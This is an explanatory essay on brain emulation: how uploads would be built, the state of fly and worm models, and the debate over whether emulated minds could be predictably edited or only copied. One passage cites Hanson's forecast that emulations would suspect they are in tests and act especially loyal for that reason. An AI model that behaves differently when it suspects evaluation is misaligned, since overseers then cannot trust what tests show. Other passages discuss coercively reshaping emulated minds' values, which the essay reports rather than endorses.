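# Whether brain emulations could be edited, or would only be close copies of one original mind

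## How a brain emulation would be made, and what has been built so far

A brain emulation, also called an upload or an em, is a computer model that reproduces the internal cause-and-effect workings of a particular brain. To make one, engineers would scan the brain finely enough to capture its cells and their connections, then run the result as software. Writers disagree about whether engineers could change an emulated human mind at will or would only have a near copy of the person they scanned. Some expect that people could copy an emulation freely but hardly redesign it, since they could build it without understanding it. Others think that access to every simulated cell would make a mind easy to reshape.

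Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. A neuron adds up the signals it receives from other neurons, and when the total crosses a threshold it fires, sending a brief electrical pulse (a spike) down its output fibre. The spike reaches other neurons at contact points called synapses, where it makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses.

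The same wiring can behave differently at different times. Chemicals called neuromodulators, such as dopamine, change how readily neurons respond, which is part of why a hungry animal reacts to food differently from a full one. Activity also changes the connections between neurons. This is called plasticity, and learning depends on it. A connectome does not contain the brain's update rules, which are the rules by which cells and synapses change state, both from moment to moment and through learning over hours and days.

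### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, uses a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, while an emulation must also produce them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail.

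A language model trained on someone's diary may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But a diary holds far less information than is needed to reconstruct the writer's brain, so if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the actual memory, or report that there was none.

The "chosen level of detail" can vary widely. One modeller might represent each neuron as a single point with a voltage, and another might include its branches and the ion channels in its membrane. At a minimum, the web edition of the survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), requires a model to cover nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate connectome, include diverse cell types, use at least point neurons, and run at the timescale of spikes. A model that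 meets these requirements may still have low fidelity, which is measured separately as how closely an emulation matches the original brain in structure, activity, behaviour and learning. *Building Brains on a Computer*, by Schons, adds plasticity, hormones and other modulatory systems, and some cells that are not neurons to the requirements. No existing model has all of these.

### The steps, in order

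Researchers first record a living animal's neurons as it senses and moves, because the wiring alone does not reveal how the cells behave. Electrodes pick up individual spikes to the millisecond, but only from hundreds to a few thousand neurons at a time. Optical methods can record up to about a million neurons in the mouse cortex. Researchers engineer the neurons to carry a protein that lights up when the cell is active, then film them through a microscope. They often film at 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to catch single spikes in many kinds of neuron. They can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light, a technique called optogenetics, and see how neurons downstream respond. Modellers use some of these recordings to set the model's parameters and hold others back to test it.

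The next stage destroys the brain. Technicians fix it chemically, embed it in resin, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The images show the shapes of cells and the contacts between them in great detail, but very little of the chemistry. A newer method, expansion microscopy, uses a polymer to swell the tissue to as much as twenty times its size, so that a light microscope can resolve the synapses. It also keeps molecular labels in place. The volume of data is also a problem. The two editions of the 2025 survey estimate half an exabyte and a full exabyte (a billion gigabytes) for one mouse brain.

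Software then traces each fibre from slice to slice and rebuilds the neurons in three dimensions. It makes errors, such as fusing two cells into one or losing a branch halfway, and people have to find and fix them. This proofreading took 33 person-years for the first version of the fly brain map, according to Mineault (2026) in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval fish.

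To get from a map to something that runs, modellers must assign strengths to the synapses and update rules to the cells. Many of them start with the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which in simplified form obeys

τ · dVᵢ/dt = −(Vᵢ − V₀) + c · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t)

Here Vᵢ is the voltage of neuron i, V₀ is its resting level, and τ sets how fast the voltage leaks back to rest. Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if they inhibit, and sⱼ(t) stands for the spikes from neuron j. When Vᵢ reaches the threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. The connectome supplies the counts in A but not τ, the threshold, or the true strength and delay of each synapse, so modellers take those from the literature, fit them to recordings, or guess. The equation also leaves out learning, which would need a further rule for how synapse strengths change with use.

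Finally, the model needs a body and surroundings. Events in a virtual world activate the model's sensory neurons, the model updates, and some of its output neurons move the body, which changes what the senses pick up next. Without this loop, modellers can test whether a circuit responds correctly to a stimulus, but not whether the whole model behaves like an animal.

### Where the field stands at the end of 2026

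The table gives the position in 2025, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe it.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Best recording of single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | complete, about ten maps | about half the nervous system |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | about 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | complete | tens of thousands of neurons |
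| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | about a million neurons |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre of cortex, under a millionth of the brain | tiny samples from patients |

Even a brain as small as the worm's has been hard to emulate. Researchers have had its connectome since 1986, and models with a simulated body now reproduce some basic behaviours, but there is still no full emulation. Schons attributes this to a lack of data. The best recordings cover half the neurons when the worm is held still. They cover less than a third when it moves freely, because a crawling worm bends and swings its head too fast for current tracking software.

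Most of the recent progress concerns the fruit fly. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In June 2026 a team led from Harvard and Princeton released a map that joins a female's brain to her nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a map of a male's complete central nervous system, released that September, with more than 166,000 neurons of 11,691 types.

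Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley turned the 2024 map into a running model. They gave every neuron the same threshold and time constant, and set the constant c in the equation above once for the entire brain, by trial and error. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) explains that the wiring and synapse counts came from the scan, another model predicted each synapse's transmitter from the images, and the modellers assigned everything else. Even so, when they switched on the sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, as it does when a real fly tastes sugar. They tested further predictions in live flies with optogenetics, and some held while others failed. The result is striking for so crude a model, but it is narrow, and Schons notes that the team silenced most of the virtual brain so that it wouldn't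 interfere with the feeding response. The model's neurons differ only in their wiring and in whether they excite or inhibit, so whether it meets even the minimal standard for an emulation depends on how much cell diversity one requires.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems put this model into a virtual body and posted a video of a fly that walks, grooms itself and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* covered the announcement, and the company's chief executive appeared to confirm on social media that it had uploaded a fly. The technical account that followed, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. A handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, tell the body to turn, speed up or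 groom, and the team chose by hand how strongly each one acts. The leg movements themselves come from separate controllers that developers had trained to imitate real flies. The visual input was, in the company's own word, "decorative". Plasticity, learning and hormonal change are largely absent. (Shiu now works with Eon and holds equity in it, and is also a co-author of the 2025 survey.)

Critics objected quickly. Carboncopies, a non-profit organisation for brain emulation research, called for agreed definitions and tests of success before anyone makes such claims. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argued that a real upload should show known signatures of neural activity, such as the pattern by which a fly's brain keeps track of its heading, which a video cannot show. Mineault reached the same verdict about hobby projects in September that used the male connectome to play video games.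 In most of the projects whose code Mineault could find, the connectome did not carry the full path from sensation to movement.

An experiment from the University of Washington supports the critics' case. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026), Bingni Brunton and two other colleagues linked a worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between them. The hybrid walked very much like a fly. Worms have no legs, so the walking cannot have come from the worm's wiring. Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that a model works internally as the animal does.

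A model that researchers at the Janelia Research Campus presented in November 2026 does better in this respect. 许 (2026) reports in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* that they linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other receptors to their sensory neurons. When they cued the digital fly to walk left or right, its descending neurons produced activity similar to that in living flies making the same movement. The comparison therefore covered inner workings as well as behaviour, but only for one kind of movement.

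Larval zebrafish may be the next animals to have their brains completely mapped. They are small and transparent enough for researchers to record activity in most of the brain. Early models based on their wiring have predicted how the fish holds its eyes steady. In September 2026, researchers were still assembling the whole-brain connectome, along with data on cell types and activity, according to *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*.

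Researchers have modelled only parts of the mouse brain, such as a column of 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a full mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and that proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks five years and $100 million could be enough, because of expansion microscopy, protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour, and better tracing software. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* mentions mouse mapping as work in progress. Eon said in March 2026 that it plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. That is hard to reconcile with even Schons's optimistic estimate of five years, which covers only the mapping step.

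No one has come close to emulating a human brain. The largest attempt was at Fudan University in 2024, where researchers ran 86 billion simulated neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120th of real speed, for about five minutes of brain time. They had no human connectome, so they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, which cannot resolve single cells. They also gave each neuron only a fifth or a tenth as many synapses as a real one has. Schons expects a true human emulation within decades and considers data a bigger obstacle than computing power.

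Any answer about human minds therefore has to rely on argument and on evidence from smaller systems, which may not carry over. Mineault points out that fly brains vary little between individuals and that their wiring drives most of the fly's behavior, whereas learning plays a far larger part in the mammalian cortex. A method that works on a fly could fail on a brain whose contents are mostly learned.

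Being editable and being only approximate are separate properties, though the question presents them as alternatives. An emulation is approximate to the extent that it differs from the original brain, and editable to the extent that people can change it and get the change they wanted. A rough copy might still have a few settings that work reliably, while a copy accurate to the last synapse might not be editable if its makers knew no more about redesigning it than surgeons know about redesigning a living brain.

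## What it means to edit a mind, and when an edit is predictable

Whoever runs an emulation has full access to it in the sense that they can read and overwrite the state of every simulated cell. That doesn't mean they know which values would make the emulation calmer, say, or better at arithmetic.

### Reading, writing and understanding

The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, expected engineers to add wiring that would let them cheaply "read out" an uploaded brain's state and write in a new one. Koene (2011), in *Embracing competitive developments*, argues for full access to every operation underlying a mind so that people can experiment on it. But Koene expects only "gradual and tentative modifications", and warns that human intelligence may depend on such a fine balance that most changes would endanger survival. Koene therefore expects people to search for good changes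 by experiment rather than work them out in advance.

The builders of an emulation would lack a full functional understanding of the brain, which means knowing why each part is organised as it is and what it contributes. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, call this "logically separate" from knowing the parts and how they respond to signals. Suppose the brain ties the features of a concept together by making groups of neurons oscillate in step. An accurate emulation would produce the rhythm even if its builders had never heard of it, but they would not know that a change which upset the rhythm would also upset thinking. Sandberg and Bostrom add that builders would need some functional understanding to decide which data matter and to test the result, but far less than a full account of the brain.

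Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the difference in practice on the chip used in the Apple I and an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip, traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors and written a simulator that gives the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording ran three video games on the simulated chip and studied it with the standard methods of neuroscience. In one experiment they removed each transistor in turn. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games from loading. Removing some of the others stopped only one game. These transistors do simple jobs that aren't specific to that game, such as helping to add binary digits, but the result might lead an experimenter to mistake one for a "Donkey Kong transistor".

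A chip should be easier to understand than a brain, because it has only one type of transistor and behaves the same way every time. Engineers do understand it, so the methods were at fault. According to *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena*, engineers understand the chip in the sense that they designed its network of transistors to have certain features and can modify it to get different ones. On that view, being able to edit a system predictably is a large part of understanding it.

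More complete data might not close the gap. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a hypothetical case in which researchers know a network's full wiring, the behaviour of every neuron, its learning rule and everything it has experienced, but still have to work out what it would mean to understand it. Artificial neural networks are close to this case. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that engineers know every connection strength in a trained network but still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that much learned knowledge has no short description. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a short list for the game of Go. The two researchers allow that brains may be easier to understand, for instance if they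 divide strongly into modules.

### Kinds of change

How much an operator needs to understand depends on the change. The table runs roughly from the least demanding kind to the most.

| Kind of change | Example | What the operator must know |
|---|---|---|
| Operations that leave the mind as it was | copying, pausing, rewinding to a saved state, changing speed | how to run the software |
| Tweak: a change to one or a few settings | a simulated drug | what the setting does to cells, and what usually follows |
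| Local damage or stimulation | silencing a chosen group of cells | what that group contributes |
| Changing one memory, skill or desire | removing a fear of dogs | where this brain stores it, and what else depends on the same synapses |
| Redesign: a change to how the parts are organised or what they do | a new sense | how the parts work together |
| Merging two minds | joining a physicist to an economist | how signals in one brain correspond to signals in the other |

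Rewinding an emulation to an earlier save erases everything it has learned since. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, thinks emulations could afford to save a copy at least every five minutes of experienced time. Changing an emulation's speed makes the outside world seem slower or faster to it, but its thoughts would follow the same course if its virtual body and surroundings changed speed with it.

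A tweak changes few settings, but its effects may be large. Raising the constant c in the Berkeley fly model by a tenth, for instance, would strengthen every synapse. Hanson doubts that useful changes to emulations would go beyond "a limited set of tweaks". A tweak can also only change something the model includes. The wiring map does not show the effects of octopamine, one of the fly's neuromodulators, as *Троицкий вариант — Наука* notes, so modellers would have to add those effects before they could simulate a dose of it.

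A local change can also have effects far from where the operator makes it. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's decisions about what it sensed.

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) gives an example of redesign, the "codic cortex", an idea from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. People see a blue object as blue in both yellow and red light because the visual system picks out what stays the same. A codic cortex would do this for computer code, so its owner could see at a glance that two very different programs do the same calculation. To build one, a designer would have to know which features of code to extract and how to pass the result to the rest of the brain.

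Writers disagree about how much understanding a merger would take. In 1994 Hanson thought that merging copies would have to wait until people had learned enough about the brain's high-level organisation to modify it substantially. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, think the brains might mostly adapt to each other without outside help. The two halves of a human brain communicate through 200 to 250 million fibres, and they propose joining two brains in a similar way, with at least millions of connections. They argue that all areas of the cortex run variations on one learning procedure, so each brain could learn to use the other's signals. As evidence they cite young animals whose hearing area developed visual responses after surgeons redirected the input from the eyes to it. They acknowledge that adult brains adapt much less. If the brains did adapt without outside help, their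 operators would struggle to predict what sort of mind would result.

Teaching and persuasion also change the brain, but they work through the senses. A teacher supplies words and experiences, which the learner can object to or ignore, and the learner's own update rules turn them into physical changes. The teacher doesn't need to know which synapses are involved. An editor makes the changes directly, and so has to know which ones to make, something the learner's brain would otherwise have worked out. This may make teaching the more practical way to change what a mind knows. Lillicrap and Kording argue that knowing how an artificial network learned is far more useful for altering it later than having its finished connection strengths.

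Some cases fall between editing a mind and teaching or persuading it. Sotala and Valpola suggest lightly linking a teacher's brain to a student's, so that knowledge passes gradually to the student without speech. An operator could also rewind an emulation and repeat a conversation with different arguments until one succeeded. Each conversation would be ordinary persuasion, but the operator could try a thousand times and the emulation would remember none of the failed attempts. Human persuaders don't have that advantage.

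### Four tests of a predictable edit

A predictable edit is a change whose main effect and side effects the editor can state correctly before making it. It should pass four tests:

1. The editor states the target beforehand, in terms that someone else could measure.
2. The effect occurs.
3. The side effects stay within a bound that the editor has also stated.
4. The method works on another brain without starting again.

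Stating an edit's intended effect first matters because almost any interference with a brain changes something, and an experimenter can always find a name for the change afterwards. Mineault mentions a claim to have turned a virtual fly bisexual, made in one of the hobby projects with fly models in September 2026. Testing this would require a model that already courts other flies, and a figure set in advance for how often the edited fly should court each sex.

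To check the effect of an edit, an operator can start an edited and an unedited copy from the same saved state. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, meaning that tiny differences grow until two runs no longer match. The two copies might therefore diverge because of details unrelated to the purpose of the edit, so the operator would have to compare averages over many runs.

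Side effects are harder to check because nobody can measure everything a mind does. An editor has to say which other abilities and traits will stay the same, how closely, and for how long. Sotala suggests testing thousands or even millions of altered copies intensively over long periods, because some harm might appear only late. A list of preserved abilities and traits doesn't settle whether an edited emulation is still the same person.

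The strictest requirement is that a method transfer to another brain. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects most experimental alterations to leave emulations impaired or mentally ill, and thinks some of the helpful ones would depend on the subject's peculiarities while others would work on unrelated emulations. A change that works on only one subject could still be valuable, because its owner could copy that subject a million times. But the owner would know the result only from having seen it, and would have to guess again with the next person. A method that transfers may still need new measurements of each brain, as a surgeon scans each patient before operating, but it must not require repeating the whole search.

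### Four requests

Suppose a customer asks for an alertness boost like that of a strong coffee. The target is easy to state, such as faster reactions and fewer lapses during a dull two-hour task. Caffeine works mainly by blocking the receptors for adenosine, a chemical that builds up while people are awake and makes them sleepy. The operator would need to know which cells carry these receptors and how blocking them changes the cells' firing, and the emulation would have to include adenosine. The operator could then copy what the drug does without knowing why wakefulness takes the form it does. Caffeine's usual side effects, such as jitters and poor sleep, are familiar, and it works on most people, though the right dose varies. Of the four requests, this one has the best chance of passing every test. Shulman's alternative needs no edit. The operator saves the emulation when it is fresh and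 starts a new copy from that state for each short job. Sotala also mentions editing out the neural effects of fatigue directly, which would require identifying all of them.

A request to remove one traumatic memory can mean several things. The customer may want to lose the recollection of a car crash, only the terror that comes with it, or also the habit of avoiding motorways. Restoring a save from before the crash would remove all three, but a customer who waited ten years would lose those ten years too. If the crash happened before the scan, there is no such save. A direct edit would then require knowing which synapses the crash changed, what else the person has since stored in them, and what strengths to restore, which the scan did not record. Researchers have switched individual fear memories on and off in mice, so identifying the synapses may be possible. But they would differ from person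 to person, so at best only a procedure for finding them could transfer to another brain.

To test whether an edit had doubled someone's working memory, the capacity to hold a few items in mind while using them, the editor would have to name several unrelated tasks. Repeating fourteen digits instead of seven would not be enough, because people can learn to group digits and reach high scores without getting better at anything else. A greater difficulty is that nobody knows of a setting that controls capacity. Sotala suggests that additional parallel computing power might provide something like a larger working memory, and points out that brain size correlates with intelligence in rats, in humans and across species. But those brains grew up at the size they are, whereas running an emulation on more processors only makes the same network faster. To enlarge the network, an engineer would have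 to know what limits its capacity, add cells that relieve the limit, and connect them to a brain that has spent decades learning to work without them. This would amount to redesigning the brain, and at present it would fail to produce the intended effect.

Loyalty to an employer would be hard to edit into an emulation, first because it is hard to define. A loyal employee might be one who turns down better offers, follows orders, or reports a manager's fraud because it harms the company. These can conflict, and an edit that produced one might destroy another. If the employer settled for a simple measure such as years in the job, an emulation too frightened to leave would meet it. Editors also don't know where to make the change. Schons notes that the relationship between how neurons fire and personality is not yet understood, and Hanson told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that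 emulations would inherit their desires from evolution's "spaghetti code", a programmer's term for tangled software in which every part depends on others. An edit might also produce the feeling of loyalty through a false belief. Sotala imagines an upload that deals with its distress over friends' deaths by making itself believe that they are alive, and an editor could produce devotion to a firm in much the same way.

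Shulman describes a way to get loyal workers without editing them. An employer could test copies of many emulations in staged situations, choose one that behaves loyally, and run only short-lived copies of it so that its attachments have no time to change. Hanson's forecast in *The Age of Em* suggests a weakness in these tests. He expects emulations in unusual situations to suspect that they are in a simulated test and to behave especially loyally for that reason.

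## The argument that emulations could be copied but not redesigned

Robin Hanson has made the fullest case that people will be able to copy emulations long before they can redesign them. Hanson sketched it in *If Uploads Come First* in 1994 and built much of *The Age of Em* on it in 2016. The argument has three premises:

1. Engineers can emulate a brain from its parts and their update rules without functional understanding, just as programmers can port software that they do not understand.
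2. The brain's organisation is as tangled as old compiled code, so functional understanding will come slowly.
3. Without functional understanding, people will find only a limited set of tweaks that help.

Hanson concludes that emulations will stay recognisably human until brain science catches up.

Porting means moving a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer who wants to run an old console game on a laptop could rewrite the game, but would have to work out what every part of it does. It is often easier to write software that carries out the console's basic instructions one by one, and to run the original game on that. The programmer then has to know the console's instructions thoroughly but doesn't need to understand the game. In Hanson's comparison, the update rules correspond to the console's instructions, and one person's wiring and synapse strengths correspond to the game. He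 argued in 1994 that a good enough model of each small unit must exist, though it might be hard to find, because physics and chemistry act locally and brain states are stable against small disturbances.

The second comparison depends on the difference between source code and object code. Programmers write source code, which has meaningful names and explanatory comments. A compiler turns it into object code, the instructions that the machine runs, and removes the names and comments. Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, asks readers of a futurist mailing list to imagine receiving dozens of tangled financial programs from decades ago as object code only. Anyone could copy and run the programs, but it would be very hard to extract one clean, general financial system from them. Hanson thinks extracting a generic human mind from scanned brains would be hard for the same reason.

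To support the third premise, he argued in 1994 that evolution had mostly left the brain's old systems alone and added new functions by wrapping modules around them. He expected engineers who understood the brain poorly to do the same. People might then have elaborate equipment added around minds with much the same motives and abilities.

### Limits that Hanson puts on the claim

A limited set of tweaks could still be large. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines wages falling close to the cost of computer hardware by the time people have scanned 1,000 humans and found 1,000 useful mind tweaks.

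Hanson also expects the population of emulations to change without any editing. In the 1994 essay, investors look for the few capable people with the most extreme and flexible values and lend them money to copy themselves. Drugs or even torture might change values faster if experimenters could rerun each trial from the same saved state. Hanson did not advocate such methods, and he suspected they would be unnecessary because ordinary human values already vary enough.

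The same essay describes two ways the era of uploads could end. Human-level artificial intelligence might become affordable, or people might learn enough about the brain to redesign minds, perhaps merging copies or splitting off "partials". Hanson wrote that beyond that "it seems particularly hard to project". He therefore claimed that there would be a gap between the first emulation and the first redesign, long enough to matter, but not that redesign would remain impossible forever.

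*The Age of Em* extrapolates from earlier economic eras to estimate that this era might last only a year or two by the calendar, which a fast emulation would experience as centuries or more. In *Paradiso and Inferno in Robin Hanson's 'The Age of EM'*, a review for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Giulio Prisco describes the book's analysis as "essentially conservative" and as covering only the first of several such ages, with unpredictable ones to follow. Hanson also expected AI research to be less than halfway to human-level abilities when emulations arrive. AI has since advanced far faster than brain emulation, so one of the two events that he thought would end the era may come before it begins. AI could then do much of the brain science that he expected to be slow.

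### Whether engineers could build a mind they did not understand

Sandberg and Bostrom list the first premise among the assumptions of brain emulation, under the name "non-organicism". It works only if two other assumptions hold. The parts must be simple enough to model accurately, and the brain must have what physicists call scale separation, meaning that small-scale events affect the large scale only in ways that a simple summary can capture.

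A laser has scale separation, meaning that physicists can predict how its patterns of light grow and decay without following each atom. A turbulent fluid lacks scale separation because small eddies keep altering large ones, so a model that leaves out the small eddies makes wrong predictions. In the brain, the separation might occur at the synapse, where a short rule for signals and connection strengths could replace the detailed chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if there is no scale separation anywhere between atoms and the whole brain.

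Sandberg and Bostrom rank possible models on eleven levels, from modules that each do the job of a brain region down to quantum interactions. Higher-level models need less computing power but more understanding of the brain. An engineer has to know what a region does to replace it with a module, but could simulate its molecules knowing only physics and chemistry, though that would take an impossible amount of hardware. Most of the experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford guessed that emulation would need something between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the chemicals in each compartment of a cell. Sandberg and Bostrom add that the first emulations may have to be more detailed than later ones, because nobody will know yet what they can safely leave out. That would support Hanson's argument, since makers would understand the earliest emulations least.

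Sandberg and Bostrom concede that builders need some functional understanding. They expect builders to acquire it through repeated rounds of measurement, theory and partial emulation, and to end up with broad knowledge of low-level processes and some knowledge of higher ones. Someone with that knowledge could probably simulate a drug's effects but not design a new sense, and Hanson puts the limit on editing in roughly the same place. His critics think builders would need to understand far more than this.

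### Lee's objection that nobody designed the brain for copying

The writer Timothy Lee objected in 2011 that porting software works only because people design computers. Hanson quotes the objection in his reply, *Signal Mappers Decouple*. Programmers who write an emulator can learn from the computer's specification which details count. On a digital chip, for instance, they need to track whether the voltage on a wire is high or low but can ignore its exact value. Nobody wrote a specification for the brain, so modellers have to guess what to leave out. Lee expects the small errors in their simplified neurons to grow until the whole model goes wrong, as errors do in long-range weather forecasts.

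Hanson replies that natural selection designed brains to protect their signals from everything else going on inside them, because any signal-processing system that didn't do this would fail at its job. Brains keep working after a knock on the head, and they work passably on moderate doses of drugs that interfere with the chemicals that carry their signals. Hanson infers that most of the brain's physical detail has little influence on its signals, so modellers need only a decent signal-processing model of each type of cell. As a precedent, he cites the 200,000 people who then had artificial ears, which do most of what an ear does without reproducing its physical detail. He also argues that an emulation need not be perfect, since one that worked like a person on mild drugs could do most jobs.

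In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, Lee argues that the artificial ear is a poor example. Engineers had known how to turn sound into electrical signals for more than a century, and they built the artificial ear from that knowledge rather than by scanning a natural ear and porting it. Lee also thinks that Hanson has changed his position, because finding the brain's important signals already requires some understanding of how it works. Lee is only half right about this, because knowing how a type of cell turns inputs into outputs is knowledge of parts, which Hanson said in 1994 that builders would need. Lee is right about the ear, because engineers replaced a part whose purpose they understood.

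On Econlib (2012), the economist Bryan Caplan dismisses the "standard theories" of minds as signal processors, to which Hanson appeals, as "eccentric tautologies". His objection is fair. If everything that turns inputs into outputs counts as a signal processor, then calling the brain one does not show that its signals are well separated from its chemistry, which only experiments can do.

Lee's other example was protein folding. He wrote that even the most powerful computers were unlikely to predict the shape of an arbitrary protein within our lifetimes, although biologists know its components and the chemistry that folds it. That forecast was wrong, since Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could predict most protein shapes accurately by the end of 2020. But AlphaFold 2 learned from proteins whose shapes biologists had already measured, and did not simulate the folding step by step. Lee's underlying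 point still partly holds, because biologists knew the parts and the rules for decades and that knowledge alone did not give them a practical simulation.

Joshua Grass, commenting under Lee's post, made what may be the best reply to the weather comparison. Suppose a brain in a jar and its emulation receive identical inputs for a year and end up in different states, but both still function normally. The emulation has simulated the brain successfully even though it failed to predict it, just as a weather model can produce realistic weather while getting next month's storms wrong. Growing errors are a problem for an emulation only if they take its behavior outside the range of what the original person might have done.

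### Byrnes's objection that builders would not know what they had missed

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to inform AI safety, gives a more detailed objection than Lee's. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes (2023) argues that builders who don't know what a part of the brain is for won't be able to tell whether their model of it is complete.

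While a baby suckles, for example, certain neurons in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, fire together in a burst every few minutes. Each burst sends a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood, which makes the breast release milk. The neuroscientist Gareth Leng and others spent decades working out how the cells synchronise their bursts, because no synapses or electrical junctions linked them. In a computer model that Leng's group published in 2008, the cells release oxytocin and another chemical from their dendrites, the branches that textbooks describe as inputs, and these chemicals spread through the tissue to neighbouring cells.

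A connectome would show no connection between these neurons. An engineer who gave them standard update rules would get cells that fired out of step, and would not notice the error unless they already knew about the bursts. Leng's group knew exactly what it was trying to explain, and the cells were unusually easy to reach. Byrnes points out that someone who knew what the cells are for could skip the mechanism and write a rule that they release a pulse every few minutes during suckling.

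In another example, an animal that eats something new and feels sick a few hours later will avoid that food afterwards, but not if the sickness comes within seconds or minutes, or after several days. Byrnes cites 2015 work by Adaikkan and Rosenblum that seems to explain the timing. In a part of the cortex involved in taste, a new flavour starts two chemical processes after 15 to 30 minutes. One winds down after about three hours and the other after about eight. Researchers who measured these neurons assuming that only the last few seconds matter would get results that made no sense.

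Byrnes admits that few people would miss food aversions in an emulation, but suspects that similar slow processes affect ordinary thinking. People seem to recall an idea more easily if they used it three hours ago than if they last used it yesterday, and an emulated scientist might depend on this effect.

The other examples include synapses that join three neurons instead of two, information that cells may store in their nuclei, and receptors that can trigger almost any change in a cell over almost any length of time. Hanson's premise is attractive partly because the brain seems to have few kinds of parts and a great many circuits made from them. Byrnes thinks there may be about as many kinds of parts as circuits. Humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes to specify the whole body, so Byrnes estimates that the brain has at most a few thousand distinct functional components. Learning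 what each one does might then take no more work than cataloguing every odd cell and synapse.

If that is right, the people who make the first emulations will have worked out what the parts of the brain do and will know how to change some of them. The table shows how the two kinds of emulation would differ, according to Byrnes.

| | Built from parts alone | Built after reverse engineering |
|---|---|---|
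| What the software contains | a list of neurons, their properties and their connections | learning procedures and other processes with meaningful names, loaded with values from a scan |
| What the builders know | how each kind of cell responds | what each component does |
| What they could redesign | almost nothing, since random changes mostly break it | the size of the cortex, the learning procedures, the innate drives |
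| What they still could not read | almost everything above the level of cells | one person's memories, beliefs and desires |

Byrnes worries about people who would give an emulation's cortex ten times as many neurons, or replace its innate drives with a single drive to maximise a company's share price. An emulation that nobody could alter would be safer, and Byrnes would like to believe that such an emulation is possible.

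As the last row of the table shows, however, Byrnes expects a person's life experience to take the form of "giant illegible databases of numbers" even in a reverse-engineered emulation. The builders might know how to change the strength of hunger or the rate of learning, but not how to remove one memory of a car crash. On this view, people could learn to redesign a mind before they learn to make some smaller changes.

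The oxytocin work that Byrnes cites was itself an attempt to reproduce behaviour from cells and chemicals, and Byrnes notes that Leng probably meant "explanation" in that sense. Finding the right parts and rules took decades, and Hanson always said that builders would need those. The example therefore shows that cataloguing the parts may take a great deal of work, but not that builders need to know the purpose of milk release.

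Builders could also look for gaps by comparing their model with recordings from living brains. If a group of recorded cells fires in bursts and the modelled cells do not, the model is missing something, and builders can tell this without knowing what the bursts are for. This would help with the oxytocin neurons, but less with processes that last for hours, unless the recordings were just as long. A good match would not prove that the model's parts were right, because different internal settings can produce the same activity.

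Another answer is to measure more of the chemistry. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023) discusses a proposal by the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, to label many kinds of receptor with coloured tags in expanded brain tissue. Technicians could label more kinds by repeatedly washing out one set of tags and adding another, without degrading the sample. According to the same discussion, if the plan fails, the most likely reason is that technicians cannot tag enough of the proteins in the cell membrane. Even if they succeeded, they would know which receptors a cell had, but would still need experiments to find out what each one does there.

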